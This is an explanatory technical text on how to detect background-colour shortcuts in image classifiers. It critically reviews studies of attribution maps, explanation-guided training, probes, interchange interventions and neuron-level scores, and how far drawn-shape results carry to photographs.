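An attribution map can mislead even when its scores are correct. Suppose the background of the 64 by 64 drawing contributes 4 to the margin and the shape contributes 1. Spread over 3,840 pixels, the background's contribution is about 0.001 per pixel. If the shape's contribution falls on the 46 pixels that distinguish the square from the circle, each gets about 0.022. The map therefore shows bright marks around the object on a nearly dark background, although the background contributes four times as much in total.

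Changing the brightness scale may not help. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps scores at the 99th percentile to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating. In a drawing of 4,096 pixels, the cap affects only the top 41. If 46 pixels are bright, the cap is still as high as a bright pixel's score, so the other pixels could still look dark.

Adding up the scores by region is better than judging by eye, but each region's share of the attribution needs to be compared with its share of the image area. The background here has 80% of the attribution and 94% of the area. A map of pure noise would have about 94% of its attribution there, so a high background share alone doesn't prove that the network uses the background.

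Class activation maps are also coarse, because they usually come from a late layer. Domeniconi and colleagues give a typical grid of 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The same reduction would leave a 2 by 2 grid for a 64 by 64 drawing. A square in the middle would overlap all four cells, so the map couldn't separate it from the background. Rescaling the map can also erase a uniform response. If the background has a value of 0.8 and the object 1.0, software that stretches the map to run from 0 to 1 shows the background as 0.

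### Location without a property

Even a perfect map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights the background, the network might be using the background's hue, brightness or texture, and if it highlights the object, the network might be using the object's colour, shape or size.

*TextCAM* (2025) illustrates this with computer-generated scenes of red and blue cubes and balls. One network classified the object's shape and another its colour. In the published examples, the maps for both networks concentrated on the object and left out a yellow cylinder added as a distraction, so they showed the same location despite the different tasks. *TextCAM* also adds a word to each map. On these scenes the word was always correct, for example "ball" for the shape network and "red" for the colour network.

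In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) also criticise pixel maps for failing to connect with meaningful concepts. Their method automatically finds concepts for each class and maps where each one appears. Neither method was designed specifically for plain background colour. When the images are editable, a swap test can distinguish hue from brightness more directly.

### Networks with planted artefacts

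To test whether explanations expose shortcuts, researchers need networks with known shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. None of these is a background colour, but blur also covers a large area.

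They first confirmed that the networks relied on the artefacts. They took images that a network had assigned to other classes, added the artefact and counted how many the network then assigned to the linked class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for any artefact and class. This percentage is a one-sided version of the flip rate from the swap test.

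The researchers then tested four kinds of pixel map. Besides gradients and integrated gradients, they used SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass. They compared each map with the artefact's true location using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The results for dog breeds were:

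| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The maps located the tag well, but they did almost as well in networks that ignored it. The gradient map matched the tag slightly better in a normal network than in a faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, unless a comparison network's map doesn't highlight the tag.

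Across all three datasets, the scores for known artefacts ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for blur. The appendix lists much higher blur scores for hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, on what appears to be the same measure. This conflict makes the exact blur figures doubtful, though Adebayo and colleagues base their conclusions on the lower scores.

Someone who doesn't know about an artefact may look only at images without it. To test this case, the researchers compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on ordinary images and concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, the similarity in the tag experiment was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But those differences don't identify a tag that is absent from the image, and a user rarely has a normal network for comparison.

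They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies through example images. The other method ranks training images by how much they influenced an answer. Both could reveal the visible artefacts, but only if the user knew which concept or test image to choose.

In a study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty network was 4. With any of the three explanations tested (SmoothGrad, TCAV or influential training images), the median fell to 3 among people who had not been warned about possible artefacts, so the explanations made them less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV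 rejected it, with a median of 2.

An earlier study with some of the same researchers, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), used scenery as backgrounds, with all birds on sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest. It found that even if maps can show the background, users might not make reliable decisions with them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected to the assumption that the correct map must highlight only the background. A network they trained on those images was accurate with the object alone, the background alone or both, so the correct map for such a network is unknown.

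Zhou and colleagues solved this by assigning labels to bird photographs at random and then adding an artefact to one class, so that only the artefact could give high accuracy. They used watermarks, noise, blur, and changes of brightness or hue within part of the picture. About 70% of their 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so in those networks nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region.

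None of the five map types did this consistently. SHAP, which estimates a region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions, did best. It put 69% of its attribution on the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though its absence was equally good evidence for the other class.

### Whether better-looking maps mean better behaviour

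Since maps sometimes show a network using the wrong pixels, some researchers train networks to produce different maps. This is called explanation-guided learning. The training loss becomes

L = L_classification + λ L_guidance,

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested in 2026 whether this also changes what networks rely on. It used the clothing dataset described earlier, in which the shortcut cue is a coloured patch, a type of photographed scene or a tint, at match rates of 50, 80 or 95%.

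Two of the four kinds of guidance acted on gradient maps during training. One penalised attribution outside the clothing, and the other rewarded maps that resembled the clothing's outline. The remaining two changed the images. One trained the network to classify clothing on a plain background of the dataset's average colour, and the other trained it to be uncertain when the clothing was missing.

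To measure behaviour, the researchers compared accuracy on clothing alone with accuracy on the shortcut cue alone. They also tested the networks with randomly assigned cues. The results for a ResNet-18 differed by cue:

| Shortcut cue | Network without guidance | Effect of training on clothing alone | Effect of guiding the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | Relied mainly on the patch at all three match rates | Clearest improvement in accuracy and reliance on clothing | Smaller and less consistent improvement |
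| Photographed scene | Used mostly clothing at 50%, increasingly the scene at 95% | Clear improvement at high match rates | Smaller and less consistent improvement |
| Tint | Used mostly clothing at 50%, increasingly the tint at 95% | Weak and less regular improvement | More competitive, but still small |

Guidance that changed the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Guidance that acted on the maps raised accuracy by only up to 1.6 points on average, but it raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. These attribution gains did not clearly depend on the type of cue. The networks whose maps looked best were therefore not the ones whose behaviour had improved most. The researchers selected λ by accuracy with random cues, so all the accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated.

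Saturation is one possible explanation. If a network's output changes sharply halfway between yellow and blue but is flat near each colour, its gradient is close to zero on every training background. A penalty on gradients outside the object is then also close to zero, yet swapping the colours still changes the answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* did not test this mechanism.

The improvements in the maps carried over mainly to other gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for methods that hide parts of the image. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) proposes comparing attribution methods in this way for text classifiers. If only the map used in training improves, the network may have learned to produce the desired map without changing what it relies on.

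A map can also become less accurate when the network improves. The researchers measured how well maps predicted the effect of removing pixels. When scenes had a match rate of 95%, training on clothing alone made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the predictions got worse for all six map methods. An accurate map of a faulty network should highlight the shortcut, so a map that looks wrong may reflect a real fault in the network.

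### Drawn shapes with known evidence

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues used drawn shapes to test the measures researchers use to judge attribution maps. The six classes were filled and outlined circles, squares and triangles, placed on crowded illustrations from the *Where's Waldo?* books in random colours, sizes, rotations and positions. Because every class had the same distribution of backgrounds and the networks reached about 99% test accuracy, the shape's own pixels were a reasonable standard for the correct map.

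One common measure, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged. On ordinary photographs, a map set to 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real maps. On the drawings, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with a map's similarity to the true shape.

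The researchers proposed a replacement, ARCC, which combines three scores from 0 to 1. The first measures whether removing the highlighted pixels lowers the classifier's confidence more than removing the others. The second measures whether the map stays similar when the software recomputes it from the highlighted parts alone. The third is higher when the map highlights little of the image. ARCC agreed best with the true shapes.

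That success doesn't carry over to background colour, because ARCC favours compact evidence. In the 64 by 64 drawing, a correct map of a pure colour shortcut would cover 94% of the pixels and score only 0.0625 for compactness. ARCC is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so even with perfect scores on the other two, the map would get at most

3 / (1 + 1 + 1/0.0625) = 0.17.

The pixel-removal test has a related weakness. It replaces removed pixels with a blend of their surroundings, so many yellow pixels would become yellow again.

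Domeniconi and colleagues also sharpened class activation maps by multiplying maps from several layers. For one method on ResNet-18, this raised the average ARCC score on photographs from 0.37 to 0.51, but on a type of transformer it lowered the score from 0.15 to 0.07. Multiplication would probably hide background colour further. If the maps from four layers each give the background 0.5 and the object 1, the combined map gives the background about 0.06 and the object 1.

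### Where maps are useful

Attribution maps are most useful when a tester has no particular cue in mind and the evidence is confined to a small area. A tag, watermark or coloured patch can show up as a bright spot even if the tester would not have thought to look for it. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody can anticipate every artefact in a real dataset. Maps also work on photographs and scans.

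Gradient maps take little enough computation to produce for thousands of images. Integrated gradients takes more, since 100 steps on each of 1,000 images require 100,000 gradient calculations. Swapping the backgrounds of the same images requires only 1,000 extra runs of the network, so it takes less computation and is more informative once the tester suspects colour.

Zhou and colleagues recommend first testing an attribution method on a network that is certain to use a known feature. For drawn shapes, the tester can place circles and triangles at random and label each image by its background colour, so that an accurate network must use the background. If the maps still highlight the outlines of the shapes, the method is unsuitable for finding a colour shortcut in these drawings. A second network, trained to name the shapes on randomly coloured backgrounds, shows how much attribution the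 background gets when colour is useless.

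## Looking for the shortcut inside the network

An attribution map shows which part of a picture affects the answer, but not which property of that part matters. Activations, the values a network computes between the pixels and the answer, can be more informative. Researchers can check whether the activations contain the background colour and, separately, whether the answer depends on it.

### Encoding and use

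A layer *encodes* background colour if someone could work out the colour from that layer's activations. The network *uses* the colour if changing this information changes its answers.

A network can encode background colour perfectly without using it to classify shapes. Suppose a network has two hidden values. The first is 3 for a yellow background and −3 for a blue one, and the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a triangle. The network outputs "circle" when the second value is positive, and the first value has no connection to the output.

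Researchers can test whether a frozen network encodes a feature by training a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, on its activations, as Hermann and Lampinen did. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that classes became easier to separate in deeper layers.

Successfully probing a network for the colour of a plain background means very little, because one corner pixel reveals the colour and a probe would succeed even on the raw image. Hermann and Lampinen could decode object colour perfectly from an untrained network. A probe for shape is more useful, because it can show whether a network that classifies by colour has kept the information needed to classify by shape. The probe's images must pair colours and shapes at random, because at a match rate of 100% the colour and shape labels are the same, and a probe trained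 to detect one might detect the other.

A more complex probe can detect information in less obvious forms, but it can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

### Copying activations between images

To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. An *interchange intervention* takes the new values from a second image:

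1. Run the network on a *base* image, such as a circle on blue.
2. Run it on a *source* image, such as a circle on yellow, and record the activations in one layer.
3. Run the base image again, but replace the part of that layer thought to hold background colour with the values from the source.
4. Compare the answer with the one that should follow if the hypothesis about the network is correct.

Unlike the swap test, which changes the picture, this test changes only part of the network's internal state, so it can help locate the information the answer depends on.

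Colour may not have a unit of its own, however. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that works for the drawings if its inputs are relabelled. Let x₁ be 1 for yellow and 0 for blue, and x₂ be 1 for a circle and 0 for a triangle. The two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

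h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "circle" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which only a circle on yellow achieves. A circle on blue gives (h₁, h₂) = (−0.34, 0.94), and a circle on yellow gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the yellow image to the blue one gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output remains "triangle". This wrongly suggests that changing the background to yellow would not correct the output.

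Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees separates the two properties again. The blue image becomes (0, 1) and the yellow one (1, 1). Copying the first number and then restoring the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "circle". In general, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source],

where R is the rotation, I leaves every coordinate unchanged and D selects the coordinates to copy.

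*Distributed alignment search* finds the rotation R by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer, the number of coordinates to copy and a hypothesis, such as "background colour determines the class". The hypothesis determines which answer the network should give after each copy. The search adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's answers closer to these. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to copy.

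The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after copying matches the predicted answer. On a task that required comparing two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% with a learned rotation. Copying groups of individual units reached at most 73% for the same hypothesis.

### Blickets, daxes and wugs

*Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a 2024 Stanford course project by Bunnapradist, applied distributed alignment search to drawn shapes on plain backgrounds. Each of the three invented classes had a pair of shapes and one background colour.

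| Class | Shapes | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Blicket | Purple circle, green square | Light yellow |
| Dax | Purple circle, red triangle | Pink |
| Wug | Green square, red triangle | Light blue |

Bunnapradist drew 400 images per class, with the shapes at random positions, and used 80% of them to train a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The network reached 100% accuracy within two epochs.

For the interventions, Bunnapradist made 60 pairs of images for each of three properties. In each pair, the source image was the base image with that property changed to match another class. For example, copying from a blicket on light blue should make the network answer "wug". Interchange intervention accuracy was 95% for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type. Bunnapradist concluded that the network relied most on background colour, and took the fast training as a further sign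 of a shortcut.

This conclusion is plausible, partly because the dataset made background colour easy to use. One background pixel identifies the class, but every shape occurs in two classes, so a network relying on shapes has to recognise a pair of them. The background also covers more than 97% of each picture. Bunnapradist randomly cropped images during training, which could remove a shape but not the background colour. The result therefore doesn't show that a network would prefer background colour to a single shape that identifies the class equally well.

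The experiment also can't separate shape type from shape colour. For example, every triangle in the training set was red. Changing a blicket's green square to a triangle without recolouring it produces a green triangle, which never appeared in training, while the colours of the shapes and background still indicate a blicket.

### Do the percentages measure reliance?

If a copy transferred only the edited property, the network would end up in the state it normally reaches on the source image. Interchange intervention accuracy would then equal the share of edited images that the network classifies by the edited property. Running the network on those images would have measured that share directly, but Bunnapradist did not report accuracy on recoloured images.

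The three percentages are also hard to reconcile with such a measure. Suppose background colour, shape colour and shape type make contributions that add up to the margin, and editing a property reverses its contribution. The edit then changes the answer only if that property supplied more than half of the margin. At most one property can do so for any image, so the three percentages should total no more than 100%, but they total 239%. Either the properties interact in a more complicated way, or the learned rotations gave some of them more influence than they normally have.

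With 60 pairs, the standard errors are about 3 percentage points for background colour, 5.5 for shape colour and 6 for shape type. The 8-point difference between the two shape properties could easily be due to chance. Background colour has a larger lead, but the project doesn't report testing the rotations on separate pairs, so all three scores may be too high.

Some of the shape edits may have been wrong as well. One worked example changes a blicket's square to a triangle and gives "wug" as the expected answer, although a circle and a triangle make a dax. A figure caption describes the correct edit. If the mistake also occurred in the image pairs, it would have lowered the scores for shape but not for background colour.

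### Effects through unused directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a copy can change the answer through a route the network doesn't normally use. In its smallest example, a network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

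Copying along the direction halfway between the first two values, from a source with x = 5 to a base with x = 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the copy left the third value unchanged. The copy used a difference in the first value, which normally has no effect on the output, to change the second value, which normally stays constant.

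Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the early language model GPT-2. They looked for a direction that encoded which of two names came first in a sentence. In a layer where earlier work had found little relevant activity, copying along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Removing the part of the direction that had no effect on later layers cut this reduction to 13.5%. In the model's main information channel, removing the corresponding part only cut the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

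Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to both the check and the evidence. In the three-value network, even a copy through the third value fails the check, because removing the ineffective part of the direction lowers the output from 5 to 1.8. They also noted that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 had changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had learned a direction from a single pair of facts, so it might have just reproduced the source's answer.

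These are good reasons to distrust the check, but they don't remove the underlying problem. An effect that appears only during a copy is poor evidence about what the network relies on when it classifies ordinary images, even if such directions are real facts about the network's geometry, as Wu and colleagues believe.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that the problem can also arise with directions that are active in normal use. A learned direction can combine a direction that only encodes a property with another that controls the answer. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such combinations in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

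The network that encodes background colour without using it shows how this could happen with drawings. A circle on yellow has the values (3, 1), and a circle on blue has (−3, 1). Copying from blue to yellow along the direction halfway between the two axes changes (3, 1) to (0, −2), so the network's answer becomes "triangle". On pairs that differ only in background, this direction gives 100% interchange intervention accuracy for the hypothesis that colour determines the class, even though repainting the background in the picture never changes the network's answer.

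Adding pairs with the same background would expose the error. Copying from one circle on blue to another leaves the values at (−3, 1). The network still outputs "circle", but the colour hypothesis predicts "triangle". The Stanford project did not describe any such pairs.

Copying can also create activations that no real image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found this with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. Many conclusions still hold if these departures from normal activations don't affect later layers. But in one constructed network, an intervention changed the answer only because it activated a unit that was inactive for every normal input.

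Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to those of real inputs with the same properties. On simulated activations, the measured departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of interchange intervention accuracy. They caution that smaller departures make hidden routes less likely but do not rule them out.

### Alignments that fit any network

A flexible enough search can make almost any hypothesis look correct. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, replacing the rotation with an arbitrarily complex reversible function lets researchers match any network to any algorithm for the same task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. In their experiments, flexible alignments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could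 not do the task.

Restricting the search to rotations helps. During one language model's training, the scores of linear alignments tracked its ability more closely than the scores of flexible alignments did. But a search over rotations can also find structure in networks with random weights. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues found that interchange intervention accuracy in such networks stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when it was far larger than the input.

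The theorem does not imply that a search will find an alignment that works on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible alignment on sentences with names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. Testing on new data is therefore an important but incomplete safeguard. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further checks, such as changing several variables at once, but acknowledges that they reduce the problem without eliminating it.

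Bunnapradist used rotations, so the theorem about arbitrary functions doesn't directly apply. Overfitting is still a concern because the final layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 values per image. Even a single direction in that layer has 512 adjustable numbers, and there are only 60 pairs of images.

### A better experiment

Bunnapradist suggested using a range of similar background colours, adding textures, changing the sizes and number of shapes, and tying each class to a position. These changes would vary the difficulty of the cues but not test whether the search itself creates the effect.

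A stronger experiment could use one circle or triangle per image, always in the same colour. The researcher would train one network on images with background colours matched to shape and another on images with random background colours, and leave a third untrained with random weights. Swapping the backgrounds would first show how much each network relies on background colour.

The base and source images should then vary independently in shape, background colour and position. A drawing program can easily supply 5,000 pairs for learning the rotation and another 5,000, including some with new shades and positions, for testing it. The researcher should repeat the search in several layers and from several random starts.

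This design gives an expected accuracy to compare with the result. Suppose the swap test shows that a network follows colour on 90% of conflict images and is always right on matched ones. If a copy transfers only colour, shape and colour will match in half of the random pairs and conflict in the other half. Interchange intervention accuracy for the colour hypothesis should then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%. For a network that uses only shape, it should be 50%. If the search also reaches 95% on the shape-only network, it has created an effect that the background does not normally have.

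An average score can hide inputs for which the hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs by whether swapping their activations has the effect the hypothesis predicts, then trains a classifier to recognise the groups. For the drawings, this might reveal that the colour hypothesis works for small shapes but not for large ones.

Colour and shape may also share activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that interchange intervention accuracy assumes that each variable has its own activations, which may not be true of real networks. It would help to test whether copying activations to change the colour information also changes the shape information.

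### Scoring individual neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for shortcut features in individual neurons. They used Waterbirds, where the shortcut is scenery, and ISIC, a collection of skin photographs where the shortcut is a coloured patch beside the lesion. The patch appeared in 47% of benign training images and in no malignant ones. Neither dataset uses a plain background colour as the shortcut.

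For each neuron in the layer before the answer, they made a Grad-CAM map and kept only the pixels above a threshold. The neuron's *spurious score* is the average share of those pixels that fall inside the shortcut region:

s_i = (1/N) Σ_j |B_ij ∩ M_j| / |B_ij|

B_ij is the set of pixels kept for neuron i on image j, M_j is the shortcut region, and N is the number of images, here 50.

In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently focused on the patch and others on the lesion. Neurons with intermediate scores switched between the two from image to image.

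Le and colleagues then changed the network in several ways and measured its accuracy on malignant lesions with an added patch, the group the shortcut affected most.

| Change | Accuracy on that group | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Disconnecting neurons that scored above 0.7 | 40% | Not reported |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 71% | 0.39 |
| Removing connections throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

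Disconnecting the neurons most focused on the patch barely helped, so they could not account for most of the failure. Retraining only the last layer helped far more. The earlier layers did not change, so the network must already have encoded useful information about the lesions without using it properly. Retraining also barely changed the average score of the neurons still in use, so it had not simply discarded those that responded to the patch. However, retraining lowered average accuracy from 85% to 79%. On Waterbirds, the same method raised accuracy on the worst group from 46% to 82%.

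The shortcut extended beyond the last layer. The most successful method in the table removed 48% of the connections in the whole network, including 65% of those in the last layer. In another experiment, Le and colleagues searched for a smaller network inside the trained one, using all the training groups except benign lesions with patches. This nearly removed the effect of the patch. In the original network, accuracy on malignant lesions was 57% without a patch and 37% with one. In the smaller network, it was 49% without a patch and 45% with one. The drop from 57% to 49% suggests that some of the removed connections also carried information about malignancy.

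Vision transformers showed less separation between shortcut and core features. In one transformer, the average spurious score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, with no clear group of neurons devoted to the shortcut. Attention heads combine information from different parts of an image, and in one example several heads in this transformer's ninth layer linked the lesion to the coloured patch. Retraining the last layer still raised accuracy on the worst-performing ISIC group from 16% to 76%.

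The spurious score, like the attribution maps it uses, measures only location. Le and colleagues show a neuron that seems to respond to the edge of a patch but gets a low score because its map barely overlaps the patch itself.

For a small shape on a plain background, a high score would be weak evidence that a neuron responds to the background. In the 64 by 64 drawing, a neuron whose map covered the whole picture would score 0.94, the background's share of the area, even if it responded only to shape. With drawings, the researcher can test the neurons more directly by repainting the background and recording how much each activation changes. The researcher can then copy only the changed values into the original run and see whether the answer changes.

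## How far the results carry to photographs and language models

A photographed street or forest has no single background colour, and the objects in front of it vary far more than drawn circles and triangles. Networks that classify photographs also usually start from weights learned on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Most studies of backgrounds in photographs and realistic computer-generated pictures use scenery as the shortcut feature, so their results apply to plain background colours only by analogy.

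### Traffic signs in town and country

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, used a more realistic task that kept much of the control drawn shapes allow. They rendered German traffic signs of 82 classes and made six datasets, each with 500 training and 600 test images per class. Three datasets placed each sign in its most likely surroundings, such as the countryside for a wildlife warning or a town for a warning about children, and the other three used random surroundings. Within each group of three, one dataset had no variation in camera angle, one had medium variation and one had high variation.

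The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on each dataset. They used attribution maps to calculate how much of the evidence for each answer came from the sign. The background's share was larger after training with correlated surroundings in eight of nine SHAP comparisons (by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points) and seven of nine Grad-CAM comparisons (by 0.4 to 12.8 points). Camera variation had no clear effect.

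The variety of sign shapes had a larger effect on the SHAP maps. When networks learned only circular, only triangular or only rectangular signs, the share of attribution on the sign rose by 2.7 to 8.0 points. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network needs the border between sign and background to tell a circular sign from a triangular one. But these networks also had less training data and 25 classes instead of 82, so the variety of shapes may not be the only cause. If their explanation is right, some attribution on the background is a normal result of recognising shapes, including drawn ones.

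Accuracy hardly changed when the test images had random surroundings. A ConvNeXt trained on correlated frontal images fell from 99.89% to 99.80%, and one trained on random surroundings fell from 99.88% to 99.83%. With 49,200 test images, these drops amount to about 44 and 25 images respectively.

A classifier could not have identified the signs from their surroundings alone, because knowing whether a picture shows town or country gives at most 1 bit of information, while picking one of 82 equally common signs takes log₂ 82, or about 6.4 bits. Telling circles from triangles takes only 1 bit, and the background colour provides it when the match rate is 100%.

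### Dog breeds on generated scenery

The backgrounds in *Spawrious* provide more of the information needed to classify a training image. This 2023 dataset contains about 152,000 generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as snow, jungle and desert. In its one-to-one versions, each breed appears in its own setting in 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in another. The remaining images show all four breeds in one shared setting. The test images show the breeds in other settings, nearly always ones that were paired with another breed in training.

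In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two settings and the other two breeds share two different ones. The test swaps the settings between the pairs. A network has to use the dog's appearance to tell apart breeds that share a setting, but it can use the scenery to rule out the other pair.

The 2023 experiments found in-distribution accuracies of 98 to 99%, and much lower ones after the change of scenery. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, later repeated the test. Both studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with these results for ordinary training:

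| Version | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2026 | Worst-group accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 80.8% | 34.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 80.4% | 50.7% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 74.9% | 51.3% |

The 2026 averages are about 15 points higher, twice the 7.3 points that the best special training method gained over ordinary training in 2023. The details of ordinary training therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method, and a single accuracy figure is weak evidence about pretrained networks in general. Both studies still found large losses.

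The errors suggest that the scenery was the cause. In the hard one-to-one version, where labradors had usually appeared on snow, the most common mistake in 2023 was to call a dachshund on snow a labrador. The images in the shared setting could not fully correct this because they never showed a dachshund on snow, so they were not conflict images in the sense used for drawn shapes.

### Smaller objects and larger backgrounds

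If area makes a background easier to use, shrinking the object should make a network more dependent on scenery. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested this with ImageNet photographs. They cut out a rectangle around each object, filled the hole, and pasted the rectangle back at one of three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from a random image. A pretrained ConvNeXt, which scored 85.9% on the unaltered photographs, gave these accuracies:

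| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

Changing the background of a centred object lowered accuracy by 12 points when the object was largest and by 39 when it was smallest. Size mattered more than position. The results agree with the experiments on area in drawn images, although shrinking a photograph also removes detail from the object.

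Fatima and colleagues further trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images with every combination of size, position and background type. For the smallest centred objects on random backgrounds, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. The accuracy gap between own and random backgrounds shrank from 34 points to about 8. The small objects therefore contained much more usable information than the original network had used, which suggests that lost detail was not the main problem.

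Standard ways of varying training images, known as augmentation, did not give the same protection. A ResNet-50 trained with several of them, including blending different pictures and cutting them together, was more accurate on objects against their own backgrounds. But it was less accurate on objects of every size placed in the corner of a random background, scoring 36.4% instead of 46.6% on the largest. Roder and Schweighofer also found that such augmentation usually hurt, and suspect it strengthens the preference for backgrounds. Neither study tested this explanation.

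### Whether better networks depend less on backgrounds

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks used backgrounds more but lost less accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Among five networks pretrained on ImageNet, the least accurate scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and the most accurate 20.6%. Replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class lowered the first network's accuracy by 13.6 points and the second's by 7.8. Both findings can hold because a network can get better at recognising both backgrounds and objects, and still rely on the object when the two suggest different classes.

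Pretraining also reduced this loss, from 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained only on the test's nine broad classes to 6.0 points for one pretrained on ImageNet's full set of classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference, since training on 144 narrower classes reduced the loss by only 2.3 points and using more images of the same classes barely changed it. When they searched for the most misleading backgrounds, they found that 87.5% of objects had at least one that made a network trained only on the nine broad classes name the background's class.

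The 2020 trend does not hold across the newer networks that Fatima and colleagues tested. For the largest centred objects, a random background lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 16.6 points. Three networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs lost between 22.5 and 27.3 points, while the ConvNeXt, the most accurate of all, lost 12.4. The two tests use different classes and cut out the objects differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But overall accuracy does not reliably predict how much accuracy a network will lose on a new background.

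### Pretrained networks without conflict images

The Waterbirds training set contains 4,795 photographs of birds against land or water scenery, including 240 conflict images. Roder and Schweighofer fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with and without the conflict images. Removing this 5% of the data lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%. A perfect match between scenery and label is therefore a serious problem even for a network pretrained on over a million photographs.

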